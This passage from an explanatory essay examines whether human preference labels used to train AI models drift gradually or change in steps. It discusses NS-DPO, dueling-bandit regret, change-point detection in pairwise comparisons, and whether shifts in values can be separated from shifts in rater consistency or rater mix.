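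The Helpful-Harmless experiments used prompts and answers from an Anthropic dataset and switched the standard from helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO's lead was larger when the switch was more recent. But Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the date of the switch. For a switch at period 80, their formula gives a discount of 0.77, which leaves each label from before the switch with less than 1% of full weight. A developer who knew the date could have deleted the older labels instead, so this is weak evidence for tracking preferences without first diagnosing the change.

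In all the tests of gradual change, preferences stopped moving for the last third of the record. With a discount of 0.95, labels from that stretch carry more than 80% of the weight. The experiments therefore show that NS-DPO recovers after a drift has ended, but not how far it falls behind while the drift continues, which is when lag does the most harm.

### Can a tracker skip the diagnosis?

Son and colleagues recommend NS-DPO even to developers who don't know whether their data contain any drift. This is often reasonable if the aim is a current estimate. Ten weeks after the jump from 0.60 to 0.70 in the earlier example, a developer who knew its date had a standard error of 0.014. A tracker with a discount of 0.80 would be 0.011 too low on average, with a standard error of 0.015, for a typical total error of 0.019. A discount of 0.95 would leave the estimate 0.060 too low, so in this case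 a poorly chosen discount adds much more error than not having diagnosed the jump.

The advantage of knowing the date grows with time. After 26 weeks the informed developer's standard error has fallen to 0.009, while the tracker's is still 0.015 because it keeps discarding good labels.

Tracking preferences without diagnosing why the labels changed works less well when the cause is something other than preference. If raters tire and their choice consistency falls from 1 to 0.5, they choose the cautious answer 60% of the time instead of 70% when its lead is 0.85. A tracker that assumes constant consistency would estimate that the lead had halved. Discounting older labels makes this error larger than pooling all labels equally would, because it gives more weight to the labels from tired raters.

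### Regret for slopes and steps

Theorists have used a setting called dueling bandits to study how much worse an algorithm performs without information about how preferences change. In each round, the algorithm picks two of K options, and a person chooses the one they prefer. The algorithm's regret for the round is how far the current best option's chance of beating each pick exceeds 50%, averaged over the two picks. If one pick is the best option and the other would lose to it 70% of the time, regret is (0 + 0.20)/2 = 0.10.

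*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) describes two regret rates from earlier work by Saha and Gupta. With K options and L preference changes in T rounds, total regret is of order √(K·L·T). If instead the probabilities move by at most V in total (the variation budget), regret is of order (K·V)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The table gives both rates for 5,200 rounds, two options and a total movement of 0.10, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

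| History | Number of changes | Rate from the count | Rate from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 0.10 | 1 | about 100 | about 180 |
| A steady climb in weekly movements | 51 | about 730 | about 180 |

The budget gives the same rate for the jump and the climb, and the count gives a better rate for the jump but a much worse one for the climb. A developer with good reason to expect a few abrupt changes therefore gets a worse rate by planning for a general budget, while one who expects gradual change gets a better rate. Knowing the kind of change helps in choosing the method, even if the method never identifies it.

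Saha and Gupta's algorithm needs to know L or V in advance to reach these rates. Suk and Agarwal asked whether an algorithm could do without this knowledge, and whether it could ignore changes that don't matter. In the company example, raters prefer the cautious answer all year, so an algorithm that always chose it would have no regret, however much that answer's lead grew.

They therefore count only significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once every option has, over some stretch of rounds, accumulated total regret of at least √(K × the length of the stretch). With three options and a stretch of 300 rounds, the threshold is 30, or an average of 0.10 per round. They aim for regret of order √(K·L̃·T), where L̃ is the number of significant shifts, without the algorithm knowing L̃.

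### When tracking works without advance knowledge

Suk and Agarwal prove that this is possible if the options have a clear order in every round and the preferences meet two conditions. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 65% of the time. The first condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires them to prefer A to C at least 65% of the time, since a wider gap in the order can't produce a weaker preference. The second, the stochastic triangle inequality, caps the figure at 75%, because its margin above 50% can't exceed the sum of the other two margins, 10 and 15 points.

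The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both conditions, and in this case it gives 74%. So anyone who accepts that model for preference labels can accept that tracking is possible without advance knowledge, at least when the algorithm chooses which options to compare.

Suk and Agarwal's algorithm builds on a strategy of starting new learning runs of different lengths at random times to detect when an option has become a poor choice. It rules out options by their accumulated regret and doesn't try to rank them. It also doesn't distinguish losses caused by gradual drift from those caused by abrupt change. It achieves the budget rate without knowing V.

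The guarantee is of limited practical use because it includes a factor of (log T)³, which is over 600 for 5,200 rounds. Even if the other constant in the bound were 1, the bound would fall below the worst possible regret only after hundreds of millions of rounds. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the proof doesn't show that.

A weaker and more popular assumption is the Condorcet condition, which requires only that in every round some option beats or ties each of the others. Suk and Agarwal show that this isn't enough. In their counterexample, a coin toss before each round picks one of two states. In one state, A always beats C, while A narrowly beats B and B narrowly beats C. In the other, every preference is reversed. B never loses by more than a tiny margin, so it is always a safe choice and no significant shift happens.

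An algorithm can't determine from the choices which option is safe, because over many coin tosses every comparison comes out 50–50. Always picking B doesn't work either, since the choices would look the same if A were the safe option. Whatever the algorithm does, its expected regret over T rounds will be at least T/8 in one version of the problem, which is 650 for 5,200 rounds.

This counterexample violates the triangle inequality because A's margin over C is far larger than the two narrow margins combined. A similar counterexample satisfies the triangle inequality but violates transitivity, so tracking significant shifts without knowing about them in advance requires both conditions. Real preferences are unlikely to reverse at random from one comparison to the next. Still, the example gives the noise view some support, because a rater with no opinion would produce the same labels as one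 whose preferences kept reversing.

### Where the budget comes from

The most practical objection to NS-DPO is that its theorem assumes the variation budget is known, and no developer knows it. Suk and Agarwal's result doesn't remove the problem, because their algorithm chooses which comparisons to collect, while NS-DPO trains on existing data. Son and colleagues can reply that a rough guess is good enough, since a wide range of discounts worked on their artificial data, but this evidence comes from data in which the drift had already ended.

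A developer could instead try several discounts and keep the one that best predicts the latest labels, much as Bong and colleagues choose their bandwidth. This needs a lot of data when the drift is slow. If one discount gives the correct value of 0.70 and another lags by 0.038, the developer would need about 2,300 held-out labels for the first one's advantage in logarithmic loss, which DPO also uses, to reach two standard errors. Collecting that many labels would take 23 weeks in the company example, and the preference may have moved again by then.

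Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to infer a person's preferences from a small set of example choices. When preferences change, the developer supplies new examples instead of retraining the network. Sun and colleagues prove that if the network is given only the choices, its predictions for some people stay biased however many examples it gets. Adding response times removes the bias in their analysis, because the time a person takes to choose indicates how strong the preference is. The proof of bias covers a simplified single-layer network, so it may not apply to larger ones. The developer would also have to decide how recent the examples should be, which is another form of the problem of choosing a discount.

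A second complaint is that NS-DPO doesn't test whether preferences have drifted. Its estimate will wander even if they haven't, as the four-week average did earlier. Estimates for neighbouring weeks share most of their data, so the movement will look smooth, and a developer could easily mistake it for a trend. If NS-DPO clearly beats ordinary DPO at predicting the latest labels, that is evidence that the labels have changed, but tired raters could cause this as easily as new preferences. Glickman's approach does better because it estimates the amount of movement, though telling a very small s from zero would take a long record.

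Proponents of tracking have less of an answer to the remaining objection, that tracking treats gradual drift and abrupt change alike. When preferences drift gradually, last month's labels are slightly out of date but still useful, so it makes sense to reduce their weight gradually as they age. After an abrupt change, the same weighting mixes old and new preferences. It also gives the first labels after the change less weight than the latest ones, although all of them are equally good.

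## The view that preferences change in steps

Some preferences change at a definite time. A developer issues new labelling instructions, and raters follow them from the next morning. A rater learns that a popular remedy is dangerous and stops choosing answers that recommend it. A company gives its chatbot a new purpose and asks raters to judge it accordingly. People who expect most changes to be like these think a preference stays constant until an event changes it. They divide the sequence of labels into periods of stable preference and estimate the preference separately in each.

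If preferences do change in steps, discarding the labels from before the last change and giving full weight to the rest uses the data better than gradual discounting does. Dating the change also gives the developer something to investigate, such as an instruction memo from the same week.

### Smooth averages can hide sudden changes

When raters change abruptly but in different weeks, their average changes smoothly, so a smooth group curve isn't strong evidence against steps. Psychologists have argued about this effect for decades. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a study of how people learn to sort objects, points out that participants may discover a rule suddenly but at different times.

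Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, make a similar case about laboratory animals. Researchers usually describe learning for a reward as slow, but they often average over animals and over whole training sessions, and both kinds of averaging smooth out sudden improvements. In their experiments, mice learned to lick after one tone and not another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials without a reward than on ordinary trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the rule quickly but took longer to show it in their behaviour. If raters are similar, someone could adopt a new standard overnight but apply it unevenly for weeks, so their labels would change gradually even though their preference had changed abruptly.

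Records of individual people support the same view. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 learning curves, each with 500 measurements of performance on a mental task. Several curves joined end to end fitted the data better than one smooth curve, even after a correction for the extra complexity. But each piece was a smooth curve of improvement, so people were changing between the breaks as well as at them. All this evidence concerns learning and performance, and may not apply to what people value.

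Looking for steps in each rater's own labels can reveal large jumps but may miss small ones, because each rater supplies few labels. If 20 raters share the company's 100 weekly labels equally, each gives 260 a year. If a rater's chance of choosing the cautious answer jumped from 0.60 to 0.70 halfway through the year, the two halves would differ by only 1.7 standard errors. A jump from 0.30 to 0.80 would be obvious.

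As another remedy, Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest lining up individuals by when each reached a set level of performance. With noisy labels, this can create a step that never happened. A rater's score in the week it first reaches 70% is likely to be high partly by chance, so the lined-up curves would jump there even if every rater had improved steadily.

### Cutting a record into segments

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, developed a way to find steps in Bradley–Terry scores. Their model assumes that comparisons arrive one at a time, each between a randomly chosen pair of items. The scores stay fixed between change points, and at least one score changes at each change point. The number and dates of the change points are unknown. The method estimates all the scores separately for each segment between change points.

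Adding a cut always improves the fit, because two sets of scores can match the data at least as well as one. The method therefore charges a fixed penalty, λ, for each segment, and looks for the set of cuts with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ over segments (misfit of the segment + λ)

The misfit is the sum of −ln P over the comparisons in the segment, where P is the probability that the segment's best-fitting scores give to the rater's choice. In the company example, if the preference jumped from 0.60 to 0.70 in week 27, a cut there would reduce the misfit by about 29. The method would make the cut if λ were 10 but not if it were 40. Li and colleagues choose λ by fitting the model to the odd-numbered comparisons with each candidate value and checking how well it predicts the even-numbered ones.

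Trying every set of cuts would be hopeless. A year of weekly data has 51 places to cut, which makes about two quadrillion combinations. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving shorter versions of the problem first. Let F(r) be the lowest possible cost for the record up to week r. The last segment must begin just after some earlier week l, so

F(r) = the smallest value, over all l < r, of F(l) + λ + misfit of weeks l + 1 to r

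The algorithm works forwards from week 1 and, for each r, stores the l that gave the lowest cost. It then works backwards from the final week to read off the cuts. For 52 weeks, it fits only 1,378 segments but still finds the best of the two quadrillion combinations.

A second stage, local refinement, improves the dates. For each estimated change point, the algorithm takes a window that stretches two-thirds of the way to each neighbouring change point. It tries every split within the window, fits separate scores before and after each one, and keeps the split with the lowest misfit. Li and colleagues prove that this gives a tighter limit on the dating error, and that the limit no longer grows with the number of change points.

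For the company's jump, standard large-sample theory gives a 95% range for the estimated date of about 250 labels, or two and a half weeks, on either side of the true date. This is precise enough to help a developer find the memo that caused the jump.

### How large a step must be

The method's guarantee depends on three quantities. The length of the shortest segment, in comparisons, is Δ. The size of the smallest jump is κ, and κ² is the sum of the squared changes in all the items' scores. The number of items is n. When every pair of items is equally likely to come up, the condition is

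Δ · κ² ≥ C · M · n² · ln(T·n) / p⁴

Here M is the number of change points, T is the total number of comparisons, and p is a lower limit on any item's chance of winning. C must grow as the record gets longer. In words, the segment length times the squared jump must exceed a term that grows with the square of the number of items.

In a segment of Δ comparisons, each of the n items appears about 2Δ/n times, so the squared error in its estimated score is on the order of n/Δ. Over all n items, the squared errors add up to about n²/Δ. A jump is detectable only if κ² is larger than this, so Δκ² must be larger than n².

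With 10 items, n² is 100, and with 100 items it is 10,000. For a jump of the same total size κ, the larger set therefore needs segments about 100 times as long, or slightly more because of the logarithm. But a change that affects every item has a larger total size when there are more items. If every score moves by 0.5, κ² is 2.5 for 10 items and 25 for 100, so the segments need to be only about ten times as long. If only one item's score moves by 0.5, κ² is about 0.25 in both cases, so the segments still need to be about 100 times as long.

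This makes the method better suited to new instructions that reorder many answers at once than to a change of mind about one of them. It also suits a small set of models or answers that raters compare repeatedly. Many training datasets contain thousands of answers with only a few judgements of each, which would make step detection very difficult without some way to share information between answers.

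Li and colleagues conjecture that no method could do much better. They note that when there is one change in the middle of the record, even testing for a change at a known date takes roughly as many comparisons, according to the best result they could cite.

### Tests on simulated steps

Li and colleagues simulated records with known steps, running 100 trials in each of four settings. The location error in the table is the distance, in comparisons, between the true and estimated positions of the worst-placed change point in each trial. The last column shows results for a competing method, which they built from an existing one that searches randomly chosen stretches of the record for one change at a time.

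| Items | True changes | Comparisons per segment | Trials with the right number | Mean location error | Rival's trials with the right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 500 | 100 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 800 | 100 | 9.0 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 13.4 | 79 |
| 100 | 3 | 2,000 | 100 | 12.4 | 57 |

The method did far better here than its guarantee requires. In the first setting, Δκ² is about 7,500, while the other side of the condition is about 30 million even with C set to 1. The condition is therefore useful for showing how the difficulty grows, but developers can't use it to decide how many labels to collect.

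The simulated changes were also very large. The first reversed the whole ranking, so the top item's chance of beating the bottom one fell from 90% to 10%. In a further test with 20 items, each change shuffled only half the scores. The method then found the right number of changes in 67 of 100 trials, too few in 27 and too many in 6, and its mean location error rose to 363 comparisons, in segments of 800. Preferences stayed constant between changes in every simulated record, so none of these tests shows how the method handles gradual drift.

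### Basketball from 1980 to 2016

Li and colleagues applied their method to the results of 24 American professional basketball teams over 36 seasons. It found seven change points, which divide the record into eight segments. The table gives the scores of two teams in the first four segments. An average team has a score of about zero.

| Segment | Chicago Bulls | Boston Celtics |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 to 1985–86 | −0.31 | 1.15 |
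| 1986–87 to mid-1991–92 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mid-1991–92 to 1997–98 | 0.97 | −0.33 |
| 1998–99 to 2003–04 | −1.18 | −0.29 |

The Bulls' collapse looks like a real step. Their chance of beating an average team fell from 72% to 24% at the break in 1998, the year their star, Michael Jordan, retired. The Celtics' decline is harder to interpret. Their score fell from 1.15 to 0.73 and then to −0.33, which could reflect two sudden drops in strength or a great team aging over a decade, because the method would give a few flat values in either case.

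The model also uses the same change points for all 24 teams. A team that improved steadily for ten years will appear to jump whenever enough of the others change. So the table can't show when or how suddenly any one team's strength changed.

Li and colleagues support their dates by matching the segments to famous eras, such as the Bulls' championships and the rise of the Golden State Warriors. This is weak evidence, because with 24 teams and 36 seasons, almost any date is close to a memorable event. Their better evidence is that six of the seven breaks fall between seasons, when teams have time to rebuild. However, they give the dates only to the nearest half-season, so even randomly placed breaks would often appear to fall between seasons.

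They also fitted the scores one season at a time and took the noisy, shifting results as strong evidence that the teams' strengths had changed. But the results don't show that the change was sudden, because they didn't fit a gradual model for comparison. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* shows that such a comparison is possible, using a model in which scores can stay constant, jump between seasons, wander randomly or follow a smooth curve. The paper reports that different sports need different patterns.

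### Adding facts about the items

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, extended the method to use covariates, which are known facts about each item. For basketball teams, they used average salary, three-point shooting and rebounds. For chatbot answers, covariates might include length and tone. An item's score is the part that the covariates explain plus a remainder specific to the item, and both parts can change at a change point.

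They also replaced the adjustable penalty with a rule from information theory, minimum description length. It treats a model as a way to compress the data and prefers the model that gives the shortest total description:

cost = ln(M + 1) + (M + 1) · ln T + Σ over segments ½(n + d − 1) · ln(labels in the segment) + misfit

Here d is the number of covariates. The first two terms measure the information needed to record the number and dates of the changes, and the third measures the information needed to record each segment's scores. To find the set of cuts with the smallest total, Han and Lee use a faster version of dynamic programming that drops a possible cut as soon as it can no longer be part of the best answer.

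In Han and Lee's simulations with covariates, their method found the right number of changes in 96–98% of trials, compared with 60–95% for the method of Li and colleagues. The new penalty is a more likely cause of this improvement than the covariates, which Han and Lee credit. Their method also did better when there were no covariates (96–100% compared with 69–93%). And the extended model can't fit any scores that the ordinary one couldn't, because any list of scores can be split into a part that the covariates explain and a remainder.

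Li and colleagues found seven breaks in the basketball data, and the rival method in their paper found four. Han and Lee later found nine. Five breaks appear on both of the longer lists, but only one, just before the 2007–08 season, appears on all three. Two methods put the break around Jordan's second retirement before the 1998–99 season, and the third puts it half a season or a full season later, depending on its settings.

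If the league had changed in a few clean steps, the methods should have agreed more closely. Han and Lee report that their nine changes give about 10% less misfit than the seven, but adding cuts would also reduce misfit if the teams' strengths had been changing all the time. Most likely, some teams changed abruptly when a star left and others rose and faded over years. The published evidence can't show how much of each there was.

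### What the method makes of a slope

The main objection to this approach is that it can only represent change as steps, even when the change is gradual. In the company example, suppose the chance of choosing the cautious answer climbs steadily from 0.60 to 0.70 over the year. A cut in the middle reduces the misfit by about 7, compared with 29 for a real jump. Han and Lee's rule adds a penalty of about 13 for the cut, so the method would typically report a real jump correctly but report no change for the climb.

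With more data, the rule's description of the gradual climb looks more detailed but is no more accurate. The table shows how many steps the rule would find, with chance variation left out of the calculation.

| Labels per week | Steps found in a steady climb | Steps found in one real jump |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 |

At 300 labels a week, the method would report the climb as a single jump in the middle of the year. A developer might then look for a cause in week 27 and find one if there were enough memos to choose from. With more labels, the method reports more steps, because the error from fitting a flat line to a slope grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the penalty for adding a step grows only with the logarithm of that number.

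Supporters of the step view can check their result by running the method on a random tenth of the labels and then on all of them. If the number of steps stays the same, the steps are probably real, provided the smaller sample was large enough to reveal them. If the number rises, the preference was probably changing between the steps, although a series of small real steps would look similar. A more direct test is to fit a slope to the same labels and compare it with the step fit.

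They can also reply that a few flat segments often summarize a slope well enough. With 10,000 labels a week, the five segments found in the steady climb stay within about 0.01 of the true value. This supports using the method to estimate the preference, but not to diagnose how it changed.

### Starting again after an alarm

The methods described so far need the whole record of comparisons. In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022) look for steps while the comparisons are still coming in. They distinguish drift, such as musical taste that varies with the time of year, from an abrupt shift, such as a second person starting to use a shared music account. Their algorithms are designed for abrupt shifts.

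One of them, Monitored Dueling Bandits, keeps the latest w results for each pair of options in a detection window. It compares the number of wins in the first half of the window with the number in the second half. If they differ by more than a threshold, b, it raises an alarm, discards everything it has learned, and restarts. An ordinary learning algorithm chooses which options to compare most of the time, but at regular intervals the monitor goes through all the pairs in turn so that it can detect a change in any of them.

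The settings involve a trade-off. The chance of a false alarm in a stable record of T comparisons is at most 2T · e^(−2b²/w), so a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but also hides smaller jumps. Kolpaczki and colleagues recommend settings that depend on the smallest jump the developer wants to catch. For a record of 5,200 comparisons with two options and one change, their formula gives these values:

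| Jump in the chance of winning | Window (labels) | Difference in wins that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 286 | 43 |
| 0.10 | 10,268 | 257 |

In both cases the chance of a false alarm is below 3%. But the window for the company's jump of 0.10 would take almost two years to fill. A less cautious developer could use a window of 2,000 labels. The jump would then be nearly five times the standard error of the difference between the window's halves. The steady climb would produce a difference of only 0.02 in that window, about one standard error, so it usually wouldn't trigger an alarm.

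The number of windows also grows quickly, from 1 for two options to 45 for ten. A second algorithm, DETECT, first runs a learning algorithm to find the likely best option and then compares only that option with each of the others, so ten options need nine windows. However, it misses changes between two of the other options. A third algorithm, Beat the Winner Reset, uses no windows. It keeps a current champion and makes each challenge longer as the champion's winning streak grows, then returns to short challenges when the champion loses. Unlike Monitored Dueling Bandits, it doesn't require the length of the record or the number of changes in advance.

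In simulations, all three algorithms did better than ones designed for fixed preferences. In every test, at least one of the best option's chances of winning changed by 0.60 and a different option became the best. Kolpaczki and colleagues leave gradual drift to future work.

Restarting can also waste good data when the best option stays the same. Suk and Agarwal avoid this by counting only significant shifts. On the shared account, the first user's old choices become useful again when that person returns, but the algorithm discarded them when it restarted.

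### Agents that replace a stored preference

AI agents that remember their users' preferences face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps short written notes about each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it. When the correction closely matches an existing note, a language model replaces that note with a new version. For example, a note that someone's favourite drink is Coke becomes a note that it is Sprite.

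Both the paper's theory and its experiments treat change as a step, although the paper calls this adapting to "preference drift". The theory assumes preferences stay fixed except for a limited number of switches. In the experiments, language models played the users, and the researchers swapped each user's profile for an altered one between phases. The agents then had a training phase to adapt before a final test without feedback. The table gives the success rates in that test.

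| Agent | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Its old notes left it confident, so it stopped asking and kept acting on preferences its users no longer had. Corrections solved most of this problem. In the theory, an agent that updates after its first error makes at most one mistake per preference switch, as long as requests are clear and each correction reveals the right action.

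That result depends on corrections being much more informative than preference labels. A user who says they now like Sprite best has reported both the change and the new preference, whereas a rater who picks answer B after months of picking A may only have made an unusual choice. Suppose a user wants Coke 90% of the time and Sprite otherwise, and the agent rewrites its note after every wrong guess. The note will always match the user's last choice, so the agent will guess wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for an agent that ignored the corrections and kept serving Coke.

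A note that names one favourite also cannot record a gradual change. If the user's chance of choosing Sprite rose slowly from 10% to 90% over a year, the note would switch back and forth, most often around the middle of the year, and each switch would look like a sudden change of mind.

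## The view that choices alone cannot show which it is

In the company example, the chance of choosing the cautious answer rose from 0.60 to 0.70 over a year. The raters may have come to value caution more, so that the answer's lead grew from 0.41 to 0.85. Or the lead may have stayed at 0.41 while the raters learned the task and their choice consistency rose from 1 to 2.1. Or each rater may have kept choosing as before while the company hired new raters who were more cautious. All three changes can produce the same weekly averages.

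In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would reveal its value. Sceptics argue that choices alone do not identify the cause of a change. If they are right, collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal the cause.

### One label per moment

Suppose a rater chooses A, A, B, A and B on five successive days. If the rater has a fixed 0.60 chance of choosing A, the probability of this sequence is 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.035. If the chance is instead 1 on the days the rater chose A and 0 on the other days, the probability is 1. Any sequence can be fitted perfectly in this way, so on fit alone the best explanation is always that the preference reversed whenever the answer did.

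A milder version of that explanation, like the coin tosses in Suk and Agarwal's counterexample, is harder to dismiss. If a toss each morning set the rater's chance of choosing A at either 0.90 or 0.30, no test using one label a day could distinguish this rater from one whose chance is always 0.60. Collecting two independent judgements each morning would help, because they would agree 70% of the time for the first rater and 52% for the second. Labels from different raters on the same day help only if those raters share a preference.

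The usual solution is to limit how far the preference can move. In a year of 5,200 labels with a 0.60 chance of A, a path that fits every label has to jump between 0 and 1 about 2,500 times, while the steady climb moves only 0.10 in total. Either a modest variation budget or the smoothness that Bong and colleagues assume rules out the first path and allows the second. If the preference can barely move within a week, that week's 100 labels are repeated measurements of nearly the same preference.

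Labels can show that a limit on preference change was too small, as when the average climbs by 0.10 and the limit was 0.05. They can't show that a limit was large enough, because any amount of fast, patternless change looks like rater noise.

### Less consistent, or different values?

The dated Bradley–Terry model multiplies the lead by choice consistency, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.67 in the chance of choosing the first answer could reflect tired raters or a smaller lead. A second comparison can distinguish between these explanations. The table shows this chance for each comparison, with the log-odds in brackets.

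| | Before | Consistency halves | One lead halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.67 (0.69) | 0.67 (0.69) |
| Second comparison | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.60 (0.41) |
| Ratio of log-odds | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Lower consistency shrinks all the log-odds in proportion, so their ratio stays the same, while a change in one lead alters the ratio. Detecting a change in the ratio takes far more data than detecting a change in the choices. About 90 labels before and 90 after would put the fall from 0.80 to 0.67 at two standard errors, but showing that the ratio had moved from 3.4 to 1.7 would take about 600 labels of each comparison in each period.

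Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, stress that choices identify only the product of a rater's consistency and values. So a rater who now thinks every difference between answers matters half as much will produce the same labels as one who has become half as consistent.

Some researchers resolve this ambiguity by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires a person's weights on different rewards to add up to 1, and shows that sufficiently varied comparisons then identify both the weights and how consistently the person chooses. But the convention rules out by definition that someone could care less about everything, so such a person would be recorded as less consistent.

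Other papers add information beyond the comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread of an answer's score, but that judging each answer against two fixed thresholds can. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses known margins, measured in units of score, for a similar purpose. One comparison still isn't enough, but several can be combined so that the unknown leads cancel and a known margin remains.

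These methods work over time only if the thresholds and margins stay constant. The rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena suggests that people's thresholds can change. Response times, which Sun and colleagues use to measure preference strength, have a similar weakness because tiredness can also change them.

### A test from choice modelling

Market researchers faced this problem when they compared groups of customers. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that the unit in which such models measure preferences depends on how random people's choices are. Comparing raw scores from two groups, or from two periods, can therefore mislead. Their test has two stages:

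1. Fit separate scores to each period and add up the misfits. Then fit one shared set of scores, letting a single multiplier stretch or shrink all the log-odds in the second period. If the shared model fits much worse, a change in consistency can't explain the difference.
2. If the shared model fits about as well, set the multiplier to 1 and fit again. If the fit now gets much worse, consistency has changed.

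The statistic for the first stage is

2 × [misfit of the shared model − (misfit of period 1 + misfit of period 2)]

With K separately estimated leads or weights, chance alone gives a test value of about K − 1. Ohdoko (2008), in *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, applied the test to choices between flats in two Japanese cities. The misfits were 307.37 for Kobe, 1,002.04 for Yokohama and 1,367.88 for the shared model, giving a test value of 116.94. That rules out a difference in consistency alone. However, the amount people would pay for cleaner air did not differ significantly between the cities in a second test. Rejecting the shared model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the trade-off of interest differs.

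In *Taste or Scale?* (2026), the test gave the right answer for simulated patients and caregivers who differed only in consistency. Real raters may be careless in other ways. Suppose a tired rater clicks at random on 40% of labels. A 0.60 chance of choosing an option then falls to 0.56, and a 0.99 chance falls to 0.79. If lower consistency had caused the drop to 0.56, the 0.99 would have fallen only to 0.94. Random clicking changes the ratio of the two log-odds, so with enough labels the test would wrongly indicate a change in values. Developers can guard against this by including comparisons with an obvious answer and tracking how often raters get them wrong.

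Habits can make a drop in attention look like a change in values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines raters who fall back on defaults, such as a liking for concise answers, when they pay less attention. Suppose careful reading adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, while habit subtracts 0.4. An attentive rater has log-odds of 0.6 and chooses the longer answer 65% of the time. If attention drops to 30%, the log-odds become 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the rater chooses it 48% of the time. This reversal looks like a change in values because lower consistency alone could not push the figure below 50%.

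Uneven attention can sometimes be detected from choices. If scores explain the choices, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Attention that varies between comparisons usually breaks this rule, but a steady liking for concise answers does not. The paper concludes that without further restrictions, many combinations of values, attention and defaults explain the same choices equally well.

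### Fatigue and learning in long surveys

Researchers who run choice surveys have long worried that respondents get tired. An influential 1994 study by Bradley and Daly found that choices became less consistent over a survey of up to 16 choices. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for the same effect in five travel surveys with 8 to 16 choices per person. All five shuffled the question order, so harder questions weren't concentrated at the end.

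They found no steady fall in consistency. In one sample from Atlanta, consistency rose by 23% between the first choice and the eighth, as if people were learning the task. They suggest that the 1994 survey may have bored people by showing the same options repeatedly. Anchor items are also repeated, so they could have the same effect.

Among Danish travellers who weren't commuting, consistency seemed to drop by 65% between the first and second choices. Hess and colleagues traced this to a strong tendency to pick the left-hand option in the first question. This habit looked like a change in consistency, much as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* would predict.

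They also tested whether consistency could account for all the changes from one question to the next. It couldn't in four of the five samples with eight questions. For the Danish non-commuters, the test statistic was 154, when chance alone would give about 14. The left-hand habit probably explains part of the excess.

The evidence from the longer surveys is weaker than the paper suggests, because the paper seems to calculate their expected values as if they also had eight questions. For commuters in Sydney, who answered 16 questions, it compares a statistic of 82 with an expected value of 34. The paper's formula gives an expected value of 90, so the result is no more than chance would produce.

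Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, allowed for people changing in different ways. They asked 624 people to make 16 choices between plans to save rare fish in an Irish lake. A model in which only preferences could change classed 78% of people as stable, as did a model in which only consistency could change. When both could change, 66% were stable and the rest split about equally between the two kinds of change. This split is fragile because, for one group, late consistency was estimated at about 49 times the level in the middle of the survey, with a standard error of 58. Campbell and colleagues also acknowledge that an apparent change in consistency may be all the preferences moving in proportion.

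Other results are mixed too. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, tired people's attitudes to risk became less stable but didn't shift on average, which is what rater noise should produce. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, consistency fell towards the end of the survey, but a statistical test also narrowly rejected the hypothesis that preferences had stayed the same.

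Even when a shift in someone's choices isn't purely a change in consistency, it may not reflect a lasting change in values. *Balancing the rota* describes nurses whose dislike of losing whole weekends grew over 12 questions, while their views on pay and night work stayed comparatively steady. The researchers couldn't tell whether the nurses had clarified what they wanted, grown tired or begun to answer strategically. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the kidney choices.

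### When the pool changes but nobody does

Suppose nurses choose the cautious answer 80% of the time and students choose it 50% of the time, and neither group ever changes. If nurses supply a third of the labels in January and two-thirds in December, the pool's share of cautious answers rises from 60% to 70%. The company sees the same rise as in the running example, even though no rater has changed.

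The average can also stay the same when every rater changes. If the nurses' share falls from two-thirds to a third while both groups become 10 points more cautious, the average stays at 0.70.

A change in the mix of prompts can have the same effect. If raters choose the cautious answer 80% of the time on medical questions and 50% of the time on recipes, the overall rate of cautious choices will rise as the share of medical questions grows. The mix also affects how consistent raters appear. *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences* shows that questions in which one option is better in every respect affect the estimated scale and may bias the other estimates.

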